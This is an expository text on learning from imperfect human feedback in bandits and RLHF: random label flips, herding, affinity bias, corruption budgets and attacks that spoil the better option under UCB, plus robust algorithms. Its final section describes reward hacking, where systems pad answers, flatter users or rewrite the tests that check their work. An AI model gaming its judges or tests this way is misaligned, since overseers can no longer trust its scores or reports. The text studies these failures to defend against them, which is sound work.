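People judging answers sometimes click the wrong button or mistake a long answer for a thorough one. Wrong clicks are as likely on short answers as on long ones, so they make the feedback noisier and learning slower. Mistaking length for thoroughness raises the approval rate of long answers only, so a learner can settle on the wrong option no matter how much feedback it collects.

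### Labels that flip at random

Suppose each click comes out wrong with probability η, whichever option the user saw and whatever the user thought of it. If a share p of users really approve of an option, its observed approval rate is

(1 − η)p + η(1 − p) = η + (1 − 2η)p.

The same straight line converts every option's approval rate. When η is below one half, the line slopes upwards, so the options keep their order and every gap between them is multiplied by 1 − 2η. With η = 0.2, approval rates of 70% for short answers (A) and 50% for long ones (B) become 62% and 50%, and the gap falls from 20 to 12 percentage points.

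In Hoeffding's inequality, the number of tries is multiplied by the square of the distance. A learner therefore needs 1/(1 − 2η)² times as many labels to be equally sure about a gap that has shrunk by a factor of 1 − 2η. For η = 0.2, that is about 2.8 times as many. The UCB bound on choices of B in 10,000 rounds rises by the same factor, from 1,842 to about 5,117, but still grows only logarithmically in T, so regret stays sublinear. The factor reaches 25 at η = 0.4 and 2,500 at η = 0.49. At η = 0.5 the labels carry no information, and above that the apparent order of the options reverses.

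Some systems add such errors on purpose. In randomised response, a survey technique from 1965, people let a coin flip decide whether to change their answer, so that no single answer reveals much about them. *Corrupt Bandits for Preserving Local Privacy* (Gajane, Urvoy and Kaufmann, 2017) analyses bandits with this kind of feedback. Satisfied users approve with probability p₁₁, and dissatisfied users reject with probability p₀₀. The regret bound contains the factor 1/(p₀₀ + p₁₁ − 1)², which equals 1/(1 − 2η)² when both kinds of error have probability η.

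The calculation also applies to comparisons, with p as the chance that one answer beats another. *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?* (2025) derives a guarantee for training on flipped comparisons, and the number of labels it requires again grows as 1/(1 − 2η)², up to a logarithmic factor. However, flips distort the values that a developer infers with the Bradley–Terry model. If 20% of comparisons are flipped (η = 0.2), no answer can win more than 80% of its comparisons on average, so the difference in value inferred from comparing two answers directly is at most about 1.39, even if the true difference is 5.

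*ROPO* (2024) shows that randomly flipped preference labels change the optimum of the ordinary DPO loss, and proposes a loss whose optimum stays the same for any flip rate below one half. At that optimum, the model assigns a 100% chance of winning to whichever answer people prefer more than half the time, so it ranks the answers correctly but doesn't distinguish a 51% preference from a 99% one.

### Errors that favour one option

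In the earlier example of biased approval, long answers look thorough and get 75% approval even though they help only half of users. This happens if users wrongly approve half of the long answers that fail to help them and judge everything else correctly, since 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75. B's approval rate is then higher than A's 70%.

The UCB theorem still holds, but it bounds only feedback regret. Judged by approvals, A is now worse than B by 0.05. Over a million rounds, UCB chooses A at most about 44,000 times on average, so its feedback regret is at most about 2,200. It chooses B in the other rounds, at least about 956,000 on average, and loses 0.2 in true value each time, for a total of at least about 191,000. UCB chooses A less and less often, so it loses another 0.2 in nearly every further round.

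No algorithm could solve this from the clicks alone, because the clicks would be exactly the same if users made no mistakes and long answers really helped 75% of them. If a learner chooses B in a share s of the rounds, it loses an average of 0.2s per round when long answers only look thorough, and 0.05(1 − s) when they really are better. Whatever s is, at least one of these losses is 0.04 or more, so no learner can have sublinear regret in both situations.

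The damage comes from the difference in bias between the options. If users wrongly approved half of all unhelpful answers, short or long, the approval rates would be 85% for A and 75% for B. A would still lead, but by half as much, so the learner would need four times as many labels. If users wrongly approve only B's failures, B overtakes A once they approve more than 40% of them. At 38%, A still leads by one percentage point, but confirming that lead takes 400 times as many labels as confirming a lead of 20 points.

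### Correcting for errors of a known form

A learner that knows how users err can correct for the bias. If users approve half of B's failures, B's true value is twice its approval rate minus one, so an approval rate of 75% means a true value of 50%. Gajane and colleagues build this conversion into UCB. The learner adds the usual margin to each option's average feedback, converts the sum into a true value and compares the options. Each option may have its own conversion, as long as its approval rate always rises or always falls as its true value increases.

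With this correction, regret is again logarithmic. The learner has to distinguish B's actual approval rate of 75% from the 85% that B would have if it were as good as A. Under the paper's version of the Lai–Robbins limit, this requires choosing B at least about 272 times for T = 10,000, compared with 106 times with honest clicks. A's approval rate of 70% no longer affects this comparison, because A's clicks need a different conversion.

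In practice, it is hard to find out what the errors look like. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) lets the chance that a preference label is flipped depend on the question and the answers, and fits a model of the flips together with the language model. If the model of the flips is right, the best policy on the flipped labels is also the best on clean ones. But the proof that the fit converges quickly assumes a starting reward model that already reflects people's true preferences, and a developer who had one would have little need for the labels.

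*Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) gives less weight to comparisons that look unreliable. In simulations, this lowered the relative error compared with ordinary DPO by 0.25 when preference labels were flipped at random and by 0.14 when the flips depended on the answers' features. However, every method was tuned on clean validation data, which a developer whose annotators all share a bias may not have.

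### Users who can see earlier ratings

On many platforms, people see others' ratings before giving their own. *Bandit Learning with Biased Human Feedback* (Tang and Ho, 2019) cites an experiment in which forum posts were more likely to receive upvotes if the platform gave them an initial upvote. This tendency to agree with earlier ratings is called the herding effect. In both of the paper's models of herding, each user has a good experience with probability θ, the option's true value, but the learner sees only the user's rating, which also depends on the option's earlier ratings.

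In one model, past ratings influence a user only through their average ρ. The chance of a positive rating is a function F(θ, ρ) of the true value θ and this average, for example wθ + (1 − w)ρ, where w is the weight of the user's own experience. If w = 0.5, θ = 0.7 and an unlucky start leaves the average at 0.2, the next user approves with probability 0.45. This is above the average, so the average tends to rise. With this w, the approval probability is always halfway between the current average and θ, even after thousands of ratings.

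In general, the average settles at a point where ρ = F(θ, ρ), because there the next rating is expected to leave it unchanged. A learner that knows F can solve this equation for θ. The algorithm, Avg-UCB, does so for every option and adds a margin of

√(c ln t / n^min(1, 2λ)),

where c is a constant and λ is a lower bound on one minus the slope of F in ρ. In the example λ equals w. Tang and Ho prove sublinear regret if F rises smoothly with the true value, never falls as the average rises, and has a slope in ρ below 1. If λ is at least 1/2, the regret grows like ln T / gap, as with honest feedback. For λ = 1/4 the margin shrinks only with the fourth root of n, and the bound grows like (ln T)² / gap³.

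Knowing F is a strong requirement, though Tang and Ho suggest that a platform could estimate it through behavioural experiments. In *Contextual Bandit with Herding Effects* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2024), the learner estimates the strength of herding from the ratings. Each rating is a weighted average of the past rating and the user's true preference, plus noise. The regret bound contains a factor of one divided by the weight on the true preference, so a weight of 10% gives a factor of 10. If no estimator can estimate the weight accurately enough, the regret is linear.

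### Why more ratings can stop helping

Tang and Ho's other model makes users respond to the number of earlier ratings as well. A user treats each of the n past ratings as one piece of evidence and their own experience as m pieces. The chance of a positive rating is then

(mθ + nρ) / (m + n).

This behaviour is sensible for someone who believes the earlier ratings are independent, but those ratings are not independent. With m = 10, the first user relies entirely on their own experience. After 90 ratings, a user's own experience counts for 10% of the judgment, and after 990 it counts for 1%. Later ratings therefore do less and less to move the result towards the true value, and the early ratings keep their influence.

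The average still converges, but to a random number. Tang and Ho show that this number follows a beta distribution with parameters mθ and m(1 − θ). For m = 10, the limit has a mean of 0.7 and a standard deviation of about 0.14 for short answers, and a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of about 0.15 for long answers. In about one run in six, the average for long answers therefore settles above the average for short answers, however many ratings both receive.

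Analyzing the ratings more cleverly cannot fix this. Any two sequences with the same numbers of positive and negative ratings are equally likely, so the order of the ratings gives no information about θ. The statistical information in the nth rating falls roughly as 1/n², so the total is finite. With m = 10 and θ = 0.7, an endless series of ratings contains about as much information as 11 or 12 independent ones. There is always a real chance that the worse option's ratings look like those of a better one, and Tang and Ho conclude that no algorithm can achieve sublinear regret.

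Over many runs, the ratings in this model are right on average, since the mean of the limits is exactly θ, but learning fails because the ratings aren't independent. Tang and Ho propose hiding past ratings from some users, assuming that people rate honestly when they have nothing to follow. The learner runs UCB on the first T^a users, with a below 1, and shows them no history. It then shows everyone else the option it chose most often, with its ratings visible. With a = 3/4, this means hiding the history from 1,000 of 10,000 users, or about 32,000 of a million. That is enough for sublinear regret, although Tang and Ho present the scheme only as a toy example.

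### Feedback that favours the familiar

Feedback on an option can also depend on its share of the learner's past choices. Faw, Caramanis and Hoffmann (2025), in *On Mitigating Affinity Bias through Bandits with Evolving Biased Feedback*, use hiring as their example. People tend to favour candidates who resemble them, and the people they hire later join hiring committees. In the model, an option's expected feedback is its true value multiplied by f(s), where s is the option's share of past choices and f never decreases as s grows. Initial counts represent the committee's starting composition.

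If f(s) = s and the true values are 0.4 and 0.6, the two options get equal feedback when the worse one has 60% of the choices, because 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.6 × 0.4. Above 60%, the worse option looks better, and choosing it raises its share further. Faw and colleagues prove that UCB can have linear regret in a problem with two options. In their simulations of 20,000 rounds with these true values, UCB and two other standard algorithms often chose the worse option most of the time when it started with a large share.

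A learner that knows f can remove the bias by dividing the feedback by f(s), but this multiplies the variance by 1/f(s)². For an option with 1% of the choices and f(s) = s, the variance increases by a factor of 10,000.

The solution is to give every option the same share. The learner tries all remaining options in turn, drops those whose average trails the leader's by more than a threshold, halves the threshold and repeats. Options with nearly equal shares have nearly the same multiplier, so the feedback ranks them correctly. The learner achieves logarithmic regret without knowing f or the initial bias, provided that it knows the number of rounds in advance and that number is large enough.

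This bias increases the number of labels needed in much the same way as random flips. With K options, each option's share is about 1/K and the gaps are multiplied by f(1/K), so the number of labels grows roughly as 1/f(1/K)². For ten options and f(s) = s, the learner needs about a hundred times as many labels as it would without the bias. Faw and colleagues prove that when there are many options, no learner can do much better, even if it knows f exactly.

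Equal shares work here because the same f applies to every option and the learner controls the shares. Equal shares would not help with users who mistake length for thoroughness, because that bias favours long answers at any share. They also would not help in Tang and Ho's second model, where a user's own experience counts for less with every rating, whatever the learner chooses.

### Judges who improve with time

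People may also become better judges as they use a system. Cheng, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Learning from Imperfect Human Feedback*, study a dueling bandit in which the judge's errors shrink. In round t, the judge prefers option a to option b with probability

σ(r(a) − r(b) + c_t),

where the error c_t can be anything up to a constant times t^(ρ−1). The exponent ρ, which here has nothing to do with average ratings, lies between 0 and 1 and measures how slowly the judge improves. Over T rounds the errors add up to at most the order of T^ρ.

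Cheng and colleagues prove that the worst-case regret is at least of order max(√T, T^ρ), even if the learner knows ρ. The √T term is the usual regret from learning with honest comparisons, and the T^ρ term is the regret caused by the errors. The table leaves out constants and the number of dimensions.

| ρ | Error limit at round 10,000, relative to round 1 | Order of regret, T = 10,000 | Order of regret, T = 1,000,000 |
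|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.1% | 100 | 1,000 |
| 0.5 | 1% | 100 | 1,000 |
| 0.75 | 10% | 1,000 | 31,600 |
| 1 | 100% | 10,000 | 1,000,000 |

At ρ = 0.5 the errors fall as 1/√t, just fast enough not to raise the order of the regret. Errors that fall faster don't lower that order, because the √T term remains. At ρ = 1 the errors need not shrink at all, as with a judge who never stops mistaking length for thoroughness, and the regret can be linear.

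Cheng and colleagues let the learner choose from a continuum, where some options always differ from the best one by less than the current error. The lower bound can therefore hold even though shrinking errors eventually become too small to reverse the order of two options a fixed distance apart. In their proof, the errors exactly cancel the evidence that would separate two possible sets of preferences. The bound has the same order as earlier ones for errors that an adversary places at will, so gradual improvement in the feedback may not make the problem any easier in the worst case.

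The paper's algorithm, RoSMID, nearly achieves the bound when values form a single rounded peak. It compares the current option with a nearby one in a random direction, then adjusts the current option according to the result, using smaller steps when ρ is larger. A designer who doesn't know ρ has to guess it. Steps suited to ρ = 0.5 guarantee sublinear regret only for ρ below 0.75. Smaller steps can extend this to ρ below 0.95, but on some problems the regret is then at least of order T^0.9 even if the judge never errs. Leaving out constants, that is about 250,000 when T is a million rounds, compared with 1,000 for regret of order √T.

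### Are comparisons less biased than ratings?

Comparisons remove differences in how annotators use a rating scale, but they don't remove a bias Δ that depends on the answer, because the choice between answers a and b then depends on r(a) − r(b) + Δ(a) − Δ(b). An annotator who overrates long answers will also pick them too often in comparisons.

Ji, Wang and colleagues (2023) ask in *Provable Benefits of Policy Learning from Human Preferences in Contextual Bandit Problems* whether comparisons have a provable advantage over ratings. They assume that the expected rating is an increasing function h of the true value, so bias never reverses the order of the options' expected ratings. For example, h(r) = r² turns values of 0.1 and 0.2 into 0.01 and 0.04. The learner works from a fixed set of labels. With this h, the worst-case loss of the learned policy shrinks no faster than n^(−1/4) for n ratings,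 so halving it takes at least 16 times as many. With unbiased Bradley–Terry comparisons, the loss shrinks as n^(−1/2), so halving it takes four times as many.

This contest is uneven because only the ratings are biased, so Ji and colleagues also apply h to the comparisons by replacing r with h(r) in the Bradley–Terry model. Comparisons then lose their advantage. For two options, they calculate that ratings need fewer than 0.25σ² times as many labels as comparisons, where σ² measures the variance of the rating noise. Since expected ratings lie between 0 and 1 here, ratings need fewer labels unless the noise is very large.

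However, this result depends heavily on the scale of the values. If two answers have values of 0.7 and 0.5 after any bias is included, the Bradley–Terry model predicts that the better one wins only 55% of comparisons. More decisive annotators would provide more information per comparison, and the advantage of ratings could shrink or reverse.

Comparisons have worked better than ratings in practice, so Ji and colleagues infer that people are probably less biased when they compare than when they rate. This is plausible, but the evidence is indirect, since comparisons could also do better because annotators are decisive or because differences in how they use the rating scale cancel out. A direct test would have the same people rate and compare answers whose quality the researchers already know, such as solutions to mathematics problems.

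## Feedback altered by an adversary or by the options

The errors discussed so far were unintentional. Someone who wants a particular option to win can choose which labels to change, and a few well-chosen changes can do more damage than thousands of random ones. This is a practical concern for systems that learn from the public. Researchers reported at ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference, that one ordinary user's votes can change a language model for everyone.

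The theory limits such an adversary with a corruption budget C, the most feedback that the adversary may alter over T rounds, and the learner doesn't know which feedback is genuine. For clicks and comparisons, C limits the number of altered labels. For numerical ratings, it usually limits the total size of the changes, so one change of 2 uses as much of the budget as four changes of 0.5.

The adversary's timing also matters. A weak adversary must decide what to alter before the learner chooses an option, while a strong adversary first sees the choice and the honest feedback. The strong adversary can therefore save its whole budget for the rounds where it does the most harm. A learner that chooses partly at random can surprise a weak adversary, but UCB is deterministic, so anyone who has seen the same feedback can work out its next choice.

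### Spoiling the better option

Suppose an adversary wants the system to give long answers, which 50% of users approve of, instead of short ones, which 70% approve of. Whenever a user approves of a short answer, the adversary changes the approval to a rejection. Short answers then appear to have an approval rate of 0%, compared with 50% for long ones. According to the theorem for UCB1, the system will give short answers at most about 299 times in 10,000 rounds, on average.

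Only 70% of those tries bring an approval, so the adversary has to alter at most about 210 labels. The system gives long answers to the other 9,700 questions, and its regret is at least 1,940, compared with 2,000 if it gave only long answers. The actual number of altered labels is probably much lower. If B's average exactly equaled its true rate, the system would try A about 62 times, and the adversary would alter about 44 labels.

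Over a million rounds, the adversary needs to alter at most about 310 labels, and the regret is nearly 200,000. The number of altered labels has grown by half, while the regret has grown a hundredfold. UCB is this fragile because it returns to an option that looks bad only about log T times, so the adversary has to alter labels only that often. The same property keeps UCB's regret low when the labels are unaltered.

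This attack would be easy to notice, since no user would ever seem to approve of a short answer. A subtler attack requires altering more labels. If the adversary left A with an apparent approval rate of 40%, UCB could try A up to about 7,400 times in 10,000 rounds, and the adversary might have to alter about 2,200 labels.

### Attacks with changes of any size

An adversary doesn't need to know the approval rates. *Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits* (Jun, Ma and colleagues, 2018) describes an attacker who sits between the users and the learner, for instance in the part of a large website that matches clicks to the articles people saw. The attacker picks a target option and leaves its feedback alone. After each try of another option, the attacker subtracts just enough from the feedback to keep that option's average a fixed distance below the target's, with a margin for chance variation.

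If the fixed distance equals σ, a measure of the noise in the feedback, then with high probability UCB chooses each of the other options at most 2 + 9 ln T times, or about 85 times in 10,000 rounds. The target gets almost all the rounds, and the changes to the feedback add up to order log T. Jun and colleagues prove a similar result for a learner that usually takes the option that looks best so far and explores at random with a falling probability. They also show that an attacker who knows the true values can do this to any learner with logarithmic regret.

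Zuo's *Near Optimal Adversarial Attack on UCB Bandits* (2020) reduces the total change to the rewards that an attack needs to order √log T. The attacker increases the distance by 10% with each try, so that UCB gives up on an option sooner. With high probability, UCB then chooses each of the other options at most 12 times in 10,000 rounds and 14 times in a million. Zuo also proves that no attack on UCB can succeed with a total change below order √log T. Random exploration is somewhat harder to attack, requiring a total change of order log T, because the learner keeps returning to the spoiled option whatever its average.

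Both papers let the attacker change feedback by any amount. With 10,000 rounds and noise like that of a yes/no click, lowering the feedback from an option's first try by about 5 or 6 would normally be enough to make UCB abandon that option. But an attacker can lower a click only from 1 to 0. Even if A never appears to win an approval, UCB keeps trying it until A's margin alone falls below B's index, which takes a number of tries proportional to ln T. The √log T result therefore doesn't carry over to approvals and rejections, although an attacker could still feasibly change log T labels.

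### A wider margin

After n tries of an option, an adversary with a budget of C labels can have shifted its average by at most C/n. A learner that knows C can add this amount to the margin:

index = average feedback + √(2 ln t / n) + C/n.

The proof for UCB1 then works much as before. Luck aside, the learner chooses B only while twice the wider margin exceeds the gap, and apart from a small constant the regret is at most

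32 ln T / gap + 4C.

This formula gives a loose bound, and solving for the number of tries directly gives lower figures. With C = 210 and 10,000 rounds, the regret is at most about 1,040, which is still more than half the worst possible, so the defence achieves little over so few rounds. With C = 310 and a million rounds, the regret is at most about 1,550, whereas ordinary UCB's can reach nearly 200,000.

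In this bound the adversary's budget C adds to the ordinary regret instead of multiplying it. *Nearly Optimal Algorithms for Contextual Dueling Bandits from Adversarial Feedback* (Di, He and Gu, 2024) shows that earlier guarantees were worse in this respect. In 2018 Lykouris and colleagues studied partly corrupted feedback and proved a regret bound of order K^1.5 × C√T for K options and T rounds. For two options, 10,000 rounds and C = 100, this is about 28,000, more than the number of rounds. In 2019 Gupta and colleagues improved the bound to order √(KT) + KC, or about 340 for the same numbers. Both expressions leave out constants and logarithms, so the figures are only a rough comparison. Gupta and colleagues also proved that regret must grow at least linearly with C, so no algorithm can remove the added term.

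### Giving less weight to uncertain comparisons

With pairwise comparisons, the learner has no separate averages to correct in this way, and one false label can affect its estimates for many answers. Di and colleagues address this case for the linear model described earlier. Their adversary is strong because it sees which two answers the learner picked and which one the person prefers before deciding whether to flip the label.

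A false label does the most damage when it concerns a difference that earlier comparisons have hardly tested. For instance, the first comparison of a polite answer with a rude one largely determines the estimated value of politeness.

The algorithm, RCDB, limits this influence by giving each comparison a weight when it fits the values by maximum likelihood. Let x be the difference between the features of the two answers. The weight is

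w = min(1, h/u), where u = √(xᵀ Σ⁻¹ x).

The matrix Σ adds up the weighted comparisons so far, so u is large in directions that the data cover poorly. The designer sets the cap h in advance. A comparison with u below h counts in full, and one with u at ten times h counts for a tenth.

A flipped label can shift the estimate by at most about w × u, which is never more than h, and all C flips together can shift it by at most hC. Di and colleagues set h in proportion to √d/C, where d is the number of features, so the total shift is of order √d however large C is. Random noise in honest labels already requires a confidence set of about that radius, so the set needs to be only a constant factor wider than it would be without an adversary.

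RCDB makes no attempt to work out which labels are false. It reduces the weight of honest labels in unfamiliar directions too, and so learns more slowly about anything new. This is where the adversary's budget enters the regret. Rounds with full weight add regret of order d√T, as usual, and rounds with reduced weight add at most order dC. The total is of order

(d√T + dC) / κ,

ignoring logarithms, where κ is the smallest slope of the function that turns differences in value into chances of winning.

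For the logistic function, κ is tiny if values differ widely. A second version of the algorithm estimates the slope at each comparison, which removes κ from the √T term but not from the corruption term. A strong adversary can wait for lopsided comparisons, where a single upset is very strong evidence. An answer whose value is 5 lower than its rival's wins about one comparison in 150, so flipping one label adds as many upsets as the learner should expect in 150 honest comparisons.

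Di and colleagues tested RCDB in simulations with 32 options, five features and 2,000 rounds, in which an adversary could flip 45 labels. In one attack the adversary flipped the first 45 labels, and in another it flipped labels at random until it had used all 45 flips. RCDB had lower regret than three other algorithms under both attacks. One of these, MaxPairUCB, chooses pairs by the same rule but weights all comparisons equally, so RCDB's weights probably explain the difference between the two.

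Two further attacks used knowledge of the true preferences. The adversary either flipped only the labels that agreed with the true ranking, or made one inferior option win every comparison it appeared in. Flipping the correct labels raised regret considerably, because the remaining labels were already wrong by chance and so the learner at first saw only wrong ones. RCDB still performed well under both attacks. The competing algorithms were tuned separately for each attack, whereas RCDB used only the value of C. But a real designer would rarely know C, and the averages come from just ten runs on artificial data.

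### Why a fixed share of false labels is too many

The dC term comes from the problem, not from this particular algorithm. To prove this, Di and colleagues consider d options, one with value 1/4 and the rest with value 0. Until the budget runs out, the adversary replaces the label with the result of a coin toss whenever the learner compares the best option with another, so every comparison looks like a toss-up.

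With 100 options and a budget of 50, for example, 1,250 rounds contain 2,500 appearances. At most 50 options can have appeared 50 times by then, so at least 50 have appeared fewer times than that. If the best option is among these, the learner has no information about which one it is and has been losing value in nearly every round. In general, the regret is at least of order dC, and adding the usual regret from learning gives a lower bound that matches the bound for RCDB.

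These bounds are useful when C grows more slowly than T. If the adversary can alter a fixed share of all labels, C is proportional to T, and so is the regret. The table shows d√T + dC for five features, leaving out constants, logarithms and κ.

| Rounds | C = √T | Bound per round | C = 1% of T | Bound per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 100 | 0.1 | 100 | 0.1 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 0.01 | 10,000 | 0.055 |
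| 100,000,000 | 10,000 | 0.001 | 1,000,000 | 0.0505 |

With 1% of the labels under the adversary's control, the bound per round never falls below 0.05, however long the system runs.

The running example shows why this is unavoidable. If the adversary turns two in seven approvals of short answers into rejections, both options appear to have an approval rate of 50%. The clicks would look the same if long answers were better and the adversary were hiding that instead, so any learner must have linear regret in at least one of the two situations. The adversary alters at most 20% of the labels to achieve this. Random flips at that rate only increased the number of labels needed by a factor of about 2.8, because they affected both options alike.

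### Choosing a tolerance when C is unknown

RCDB needs a value for C to set its cap. A designer who doesn't know C can choose a tolerance and run the algorithm with C set to that tolerance. The regret is of order d√T + d × tolerance if the adversary flips no more labels than the tolerance, but there is no guarantee if it flips more.

A tolerance of √T is attractive because it doesn't raise the order of the regret. Over 10,000 rounds, it protects against 100 flips and roughly doubles the bound. Protecting against 1,000 flips makes the bound 11 times as large as it would be without an adversary, even if no attack occurs.

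No algorithm can avoid this choice entirely. For the corresponding problem with numerical rewards, Di and colleagues cite a 2022 proof by He and colleagues that if a learner has nearly optimal regret when nobody interferes, a strong adversary with a budget beyond order √T can make its regret linear. Against a weak adversary, a method from the same year called COBE can turn any algorithm that requires C into one that doesn't, but it fails if the adversary can see the learner's choice before acting.

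A designer must therefore decide how much performance to give up when no one is attacking. A budget of √T seems optimistic to me for a system that anyone on the internet can rate, but only if false accounts are cheap, since a determined group could then supply a steady share of all ratings.

### Late labels and worst cases

In *Robust Linear Dueling Bandits with Post-serving Context under Unknown Delays* (Oh, 2026), an adversary can flip up to C labels, and each label also reaches the learner after an unknown delay. The learner sees some features of an option, such as a restaurant's delivery time, only after choosing it. Delays make false labels more dangerous, because each label has more influence when the learner has few of them.

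Oh nevertheless proves that the two problems' effects on regret add instead of multiplying. The regret is of order d(√T + C + D), where D is the average delay if delays are random and the square root of the total delay if an adversary chooses them. If the delays in 10,000 rounds average 100, for a total of a million, D is 100 for random delays and 1,000 for adversarial ones. The adversarial figure is higher because an adversary with a total delay of a million could withhold every label from the first 1,400 rounds until those rounds were over. The algorithm uses weights much like those of RCDB, and setting them as the theory prescribes again requires knowing both budgets.

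False labels matter more when a designer cares about rare bad outcomes. In *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, Ni and Lai (2026) study a learner that maximises the average result of its worst attempts, say the worst 5%, rather than of all attempts. This average is called the conditional value-at-risk. In each round, a person compares the learner's attempt with a fixed reference attempt, and a strong adversary may flip C of the labels.

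If q is the share of attempts that counts, the main terms of the regret are of order

(d/κ) × (√(T/q) + C/q).

At q = 5%, the regret from ordinary learning rises by a factor of about 4.5 and the regret from false labels by a factor of 20. If the learner overrates the worst five of 100 attempts by 1 each, its estimate of the average over all 100 is too high by only 0.05, but its estimate of the average over the worst five is too high by 1. An adversary can therefore do the most harm by making dangerous attempts look acceptable. In simulations with four kinds of attack, the method consistently had lower regret with weighted comparisons than with unweighted ones.

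### Why self-promotion costs more

After these attacks, it may seem surprising that Feng and colleagues prove ordinary UCB robust to manipulation. In their model of restaurants competing for recommendations, each option can raise its own feedback whenever the learner chooses it, up to a total budget. If Bᵢ is the budget of option i, that option adds at most

max(3Bᵢ, 81σ² ln T / gap) + 1 + 3 × gap

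to the regret. The total is therefore at most of order max(B, K ln T), where B is the sum of all the budgets. The regret stays sublinear as long as B grows more slowly than T. By contrast, the attack by Jun and colleagues breaks UCB with a budget of order log T.

The two results differ in whose feedback the manipulator can change. Suppose long answers (B) had a backer who could turn rejections of B into approvals but couldn't change the clicks on A. B needs an average of 0.7 to look as good as A, but honest clicks on B average only 0.5. The backer therefore has to alter about 0.2 labels for every time the system chooses B, and each of those choices adds 0.2 to the regret. The regret from choosing B is thus roughly equal to the number of labels the backer alters, which is where the term in B comes from.

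An adversary who makes A look bad does not have to keep altering feedback. The system then rarely chooses A, so it gets little honest feedback to correct the false impression, and it keeps choosing B.

To do as much damage as the spoiling attack, B's backer would have to limit A to about 300 tries in 10,000 rounds. At that count A's margin is about 0.25, so B would need an average of about 0.9, and the backer would have to alter about 3,900 labels. The adversary who spoils A needs to alter at most 210. Jun and colleagues likewise note that promoting an option directly requires changes to the feedback that grow in proportion to T, while lowering its rivals' feedback requires changes that grow only as log T.

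Feng and colleagues also show that, against UCB, an option does best to spend its whole budget as early as possible, whatever the other options do. If feedback has a maximum, as star ratings do, the option should raise its feedback to that maximum at every opportunity until the budget is gone. When all the options follow this strategy, the regret grows in proportion to the total budget, so the upper bound is essentially tight.

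The theorem covers self-promotion, and it also holds when a single adversary can raise or lower the feedback on every option except the best one. UCB does require that nobody lowers the best option's feedback. A site that lets restaurants offer discounts to their own customers meets this condition, at least roughly. If restaurants can also post false reviews of their competitors, the site no longer meets it, and a small number of those reviews could be enough to make UCB fail.

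The budget is the other important condition. Whenever the system gives a long answer that looks thorough, the answer gains extra approvals without effort from anyone. The budget for such answers in the theorem therefore grows in proportion to the number of times the system chooses them, so the bound no longer rules out linear regret.

### Options that misreport what they are

Options can also mislead a learner without changing any feedback. Li and Zhong (2026), in *MESHA*, take the example of a platform that wants to hire the best of K applicants after T interviews. Each applicant submits a profile, which may be false, and each interview gives a noisy score that depends on the true profile. Only the final choice counts, so poor interviews along the way aren't treated as a loss.

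When profiles are honest, efficient methods use them to decide whom to interview. If quality is a linear function of a few features, an interview with one applicant also provides information about others, so the platform can concentrate on the most informative applicants. But weaker applicants can coordinate false profiles so that the best applicant's features look like a mixture of theirs. A platform using the standard method then judges interviews with the best applicant unnecessary and never learns how good that person is. Checking the weaker applicants' scores against their profiles doesn't help, because they can arrange to pass the check.

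Li and Zhong solve this by ignoring the profiles when allocating interviews. Their algorithm splits each stage's interviews equally among the remaining applicants, drops about half of the applicants and repeats. With eight applicants and 240 interviews, each applicant gets 10 interviews in the first stage, the remaining four get 20 each in the second, and the last two get 40 each in the third.

At the end of each stage, the algorithm also compares the scores predicted from each applicant's profile with the scores from the interviews, and removes the applicant if the two differ too much. This gives applicants who want the job a reason not to exaggerate by much. The analysis assumes that the applicants have reached a Nash equilibrium, where none of them could improve their chances by changing only their own strategy. Under this assumption, the probability of missing every nearly best applicant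 falls exponentially with the number of interviews, though more slowly because profiles may be dishonest.

Equal sampling also protected the learner in the hiring model of Faw and colleagues, where feedback favoured familiar options. In both cases, it keeps the learner from abandoning options because of a false impression. However, it also makes the learner try poor options many times, which is acceptable in a trial period but not in a system that has to serve its users well from the start.

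## Systems that exploit their judges' errors

A learner can settle on an overrated option even if nobody tampers with the feedback. If it searches widely and keeps whatever scores best, it is likely to find options its judges overrate. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) describes a system that Dario Amodei and Jack Clark trained to play a boat-racing game. The system steered the boat in circles in a small lagoon, repeatedly hitting the same targets, and got a high score while losing every race.

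Exploiting a judge's errors is called reward hacking. The system scores well on the feedback, or on a model of it, without achieving the true value that the score was meant to measure. Language models do this when they pad their answers, agree with whatever the user believes or invent a chain of reasoning to justify a guess. A coding system may rewrite the tests that check its work. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) also cites a stricter definition, under which behaviour counts as reward hacking only if pursuing the score lowers the true value. That narrower case is usually called overoptimisation.

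### Errors in the model and errors in the judge

In RLHF, a score can be wrong for two reasons, and the difference between score and true value splits accordingly:

score − true value = (score − expected feedback) + (expected feedback − true value).

The first bracket is the reward model's error. Suppose annotators have only seen answers of up to 500 words and preferred the longer ones. The reward model may then give a very high score to a 5,000-word answer that the same annotators would reject if they saw it. Asking them to judge that answer is enough to correct the score.

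The second bracket is the judge's error. If annotators prefer a confident wrong answer to a hesitant right one, their new labels will agree with the score, as with the long answers that looked thorough.

Replacing the judge changes the errors but does not necessarily remove them. Wang and colleagues point out that an AI judge also has blind spots, and that a program which checks only the final answer to a mathematics problem accepts a lucky guess as well as a proof. They suggest that when developers update the judge and the model in turn, the two may come to share blind spots instead of losing them.

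### How a wider search finds misjudged answers

Suppose judges overrate 1% of the answers a system could give, and rate each of these above the best honest answer. If the system draws n answers at random, the chance that at least one is overrated is 1 − 0.99^n, which is 10% for 10 answers, 63% for 100 and 99% for 500.

Suppose also that the misjudged answers are worthless, and that the judges correctly rate the honest ones, whose true values are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The best of n honest answers then has an average true value of n/(n + 1). If the system always gives the top-rated answer, that answer's expected true value is 0.99^n × n/(n + 1).

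| Answers searched | Chance of a misjudged answer | Expected true value of the top-rated answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.50 |
| 10 | 10% | 0.82 |
| 100 | 63% | 0.36 |
| 500 | 99% | 0.01 |

In the table, the chosen answer's rating keeps rising as the system searches more answers, but its true value peaks at about 10 answers and then falls sharply. In this example, the best number of answers to search is roughly one divided by the square root of the misjudged share, so judges who err a hundred times less often make it worth searching only ten times as many answers.

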